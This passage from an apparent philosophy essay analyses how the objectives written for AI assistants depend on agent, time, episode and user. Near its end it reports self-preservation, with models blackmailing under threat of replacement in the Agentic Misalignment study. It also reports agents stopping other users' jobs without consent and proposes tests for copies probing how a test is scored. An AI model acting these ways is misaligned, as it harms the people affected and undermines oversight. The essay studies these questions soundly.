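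A third possibility is that the assistant is doing two jobs at the same time, such as drafting Wen's letter and checking Tomas's accounts. This case resembles Parfit's divided mind. We could add an index for the job, so that the principal depends on the agent, the time and the job. We would need a combining rule only if the jobs competed for something.

The published documents contain several combining rules. A ranking such as Microsoft's settles conflicts between an operator and a user, but not between two users, who have the same rank. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec generally lets a later instruction replace an earlier one of the same rank (OpenAI, 2025). This makes sense when one person changes her mind. But if Wen and Tomas are equal users, it would let whoever wrote last decide how to spend the money, which seems a bad way to settle a disagreement.

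Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, is more flexible. An operator can tell Claude how to prioritise different users, and one user may have authority over a project's design while another has authority over its resources. The principal therefore depends on the subject of the decision as well as on the agent and the time. The subject is part of what the assistant is deciding, so it belongs inside the brackets and isn't a fourth position from which anyone acts. If Tomas is in charge of the budget, the assistant should follow his instructions about the money, and nobody has to weigh his interests against Wen's.

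### What the agent is when many copies run

So far x has stood for "an assistant", but a company may run thousands of copies of one model at the same time. The agent could be the *model*, meaning the trained system that all the copies share. It could be an *instance*, one running copy with its own conversation or task. Or it could be a *deployment*, all the instances that serve one operator's product. Each choice changes what "my" refers to:

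| What x is | x's users at t | Lies that count as x's own |
|---|---|---|
| An instance | Usually one person | Those it tells in its own conversation |
| A deployment | Everyone using one product | Those any instance in that product tells |
| A model | Everyone using any product that runs the model | Those any instance of the model tells |

"Promote my user's welfare" is agent-relative in every row, since different instances, deployments and models have different users, but the conflicts it produces depend on what x is. If x is an instance, two copies of the same model can have opposed aims, for example when one serves a buyer and the other a seller. If x is the model, the two copies share an aim that includes both people's welfare, and only different models can have opposed aims.

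The fifth objective changes even more. An instance is in one episode at a time, so x and t determine which episode is "this episode". A model may be in thousands of episodes at once during training, in which case x and t don't pick out a single one. We would have to give the episode its own outer variable or change the aim to the model's reward over all current episodes. So whether the episode is an independent index depends on what counts as the agent. The same is true of the user, since a model with a million users has the problem of Wen and Tomas on a larger scale.

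When companies say whom their documents cover, they usually name models. Hennis stresses that Microsoft's code covers the company's own MAI models wherever an operator deploys them, but not other models that Microsoft hosts. The current text of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers mainline, general-access Claude models. But "the user" makes much better sense relative to an instance than to a model. A rule can still be written for a model, since it can apply to every instance of that model. In canonical form, the model's name then comes before the brackets and restricts who x can be.

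Whether x is an instance or the model matters for constraints. Suppose an instance could tell its user a lie that would, at the same moment, prevent five other instances of the model from lying. If x is an instance, the rule "x tells no lie at t" forbids this lie, for the same reason that the bystander must not kill to stop Belle. If x is the model, it will lie at t whatever this instance does, either once or five times, so a rule that x minimise its own lying at each moment requires the one lie. Making the rule time-relative doesn't help, because all the lies happen at once. Cases where one agent can do many things at the same moment, and prevent some of them by doing another, are rare among people, but copies make them common.

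Anthropic's constitution includes some absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, such as never helping with an attack that uses biological weapons. Anthropic explains that these constraints restrict Claude's own actions and are not goals for Claude to promote. They are therefore agent-relative, and don't require Claude to do whatever would prevent such attacks. Anthropic also says that Claude should comply with a hard constraint now even if this will predictably lead to its being retrained to violate one later. If the retrained model would still be the same agent, this is the verdict that Raskolnikov must not kill today to prevent his own later killings, so the constraint is time-relative. If the retrained model would be a different agent, it is the ordinary verdict that one must not kill to prevent somebody else's killings. Since the constraint is relative to both agents and times,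 Anthropic doesn't need to decide whether Claude survives retraining.

Classifying a constraint correctly does not make it safe. In *Deontology and Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2024), William D'Alessandro argues that systems governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe, and that morally acceptable behaviour and safe behaviour can differ. Agent-relative constraints show one way this might happen. A system that never kills satisfies "x does not kill at t" even if it does nothing to stop a preventable disaster or other systems kill people. A designer who wants fewer deaths overall also needs a rule whose goal does not mention x.

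Even when copies share an ultimate aim, their instructions may have to distinguish between them. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents each had to send a job to one of two resources. Resource A could complete six jobs and resource B could complete two. All nine agents got the same prompt and the same evidence that A was working again after an earlier failure, and none could see what the others chose. In one condition, nine agents using a model called Haiku all chose A in each of the 24 runs, so A completed six jobs and B completed none. If one agent had chosen B instead, its job would certainly have been completed, whereas at A it had only a six-in-nine chance.

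The copies could not reliably do better than this by following one fixed instruction. "Choose A" gives six completed jobs and "choose B" gives two. If each copy chose A at random with a probability of three quarters, they would complete about 7.4 jobs on average. To be sure of eight, the instruction must refer to the particular copy, for instance by numbering the copies and sending the first six to A. They can still share the neutral ultimate aim of getting as many jobs done as possible, and only their derived aims would differ.

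### One agent for each user, or one for everybody

Suppose each agent is instructed to serve its users. If a single agent serves everyone, it has one aim. If each person has a separate agent, the same instruction gives the agents different aims, and they may end up like the two parents who each help their own child. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in 77 scenarios where several people's requests competed for a shared resource. It tested up to five models in each of four settings and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users. In the other two, each user had an agent, and the agents could message one another in only one of them.

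The settings were a laboratory in which researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget, a software project whose agents had to get changes approved before a deadline, a fully booked clinic, and groups of people ordering food or booking trips together. In the clinic, an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving somebody else's routine appointment, and it succeeded if the urgent patient was seen in time and the other patient got a new appointment. In the first two settings, the score was the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible. The results for two of the models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were:

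| Setting | Opus 5: one agent per user | Opus 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent per user | Sonnet 5: one agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

The teams in this table could exchange messages. Without messages, the scores for the computing budget fell to 7% and 2%. In the group bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the researchers recorded whether the final order followed it. The coordinator followed the request about twice as often as the teams with messages.

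The details of the experiments suggest that the teams did worse mostly for reasons other than their members' different aims. Different aims could have this effect, as in the two-parent dilemma, because the score for a group is agent-neutral and an agent that served its own user perfectly could still lower it. But in the laboratory, when teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action dropped from 66% to 10%, and an agent that does nothing isn't serving its own user either. In the group bookings, the request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's context when it ordered only 47–67% of the time, because agents ordered before reading their messages. Blocking the order until the agent had read them fixed 73% of the bookings that had failed with Opus 5, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%.

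The clinic gives the strongest evidence that the agents' different aims alone do not explain the gap between team and coordinator. The researchers instructed every agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information that came through other callers, and to book before ending the call. Each patient still had a separate agent, but the team's success rate rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, both higher than the coordinator's. The gap was already small for some models when information about a patient came in a single call instead of several. With GPT-5.6-sol, the team succeeded 92.8% of the time and the coordinator 96.8%.

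Some behaviour in the laboratory looks like a conflict between users. Agents using GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A rule to maximise the total value of the work could therefore recommend stopping a colleague's job, while a constraint against interfering with other people's work would forbid it. Paliskara and colleagues treat the interference as undesirable despite the better scores, so they care about more than the value of completed work.

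Comparing a team with a coordinator changes both how many people each agent works for and how much each agent knows. A cleaner test of relative aims would keep the agents and their information separate but instruct them all to do what is best for the whole group. Paliskara and colleagues came close to this in the software project. They told the agents the release manager's order of priority and had a lead agent announce which change to drop, and the teams reached 97% with both models. Opus 5 agents who knew the order did about as well without a lead. Knowing the order helped either because the agents now shared a standard or because they had learned which changes were most valuable, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

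### Which goal a trained model has

The procedure classifies a written objective, but training may produce a model with a different one. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution, and Hennis reports that Microsoft was not yet using its draft to train models. To find out which index a trained model's goal has, researchers have to run the check on the result as an experiment, changing the agent or the time and keeping everything else the same.

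To test for the agent index, researchers can tell a model that another system will replace it and pursue the same goal. If the model's goal is neutral, the replacement will serve it just as well, and the model has no reason to resist. If its goal is that *it* should achieve something, or that it should go on operating, it does have a reason to resist. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put models from several developers in simulated companies. They found that the threat of replacement could be enough to make models do harmful things, such as blackmail, even when the model's goal didn't conflict with the company's. This is some evidence of goals that refer to the model itself. OpenAI explicitly rules out such goals for its own models when it forbids them to pursue self-preservation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the scenarios deliberately left the models few other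 options, and a model without such a goal could be imitating stories in which machines resist replacement.

Episodes are harder to test because many goals lead to the same behaviour within one episode. Suppose many copies of a model take the same test, each in its own episode, and work together to find out how the test is scored.

An agent would want this information whether it wanted a high score in its own episode, high scores for all the copies, or high scores in later episodes. Cooperation among the copies wouldn't show which of these they wanted, because each could gain from what the others found out. To test whose scores an agent wants to raise, one could give it information that is useful only to the other copies and lower its own score if it passes the information on. An agent that aims only at its own reward in this episode would keep the information to itself. To test the time index,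 one could let an agent give up some of its score now so that the same model will score higher in its next episode.
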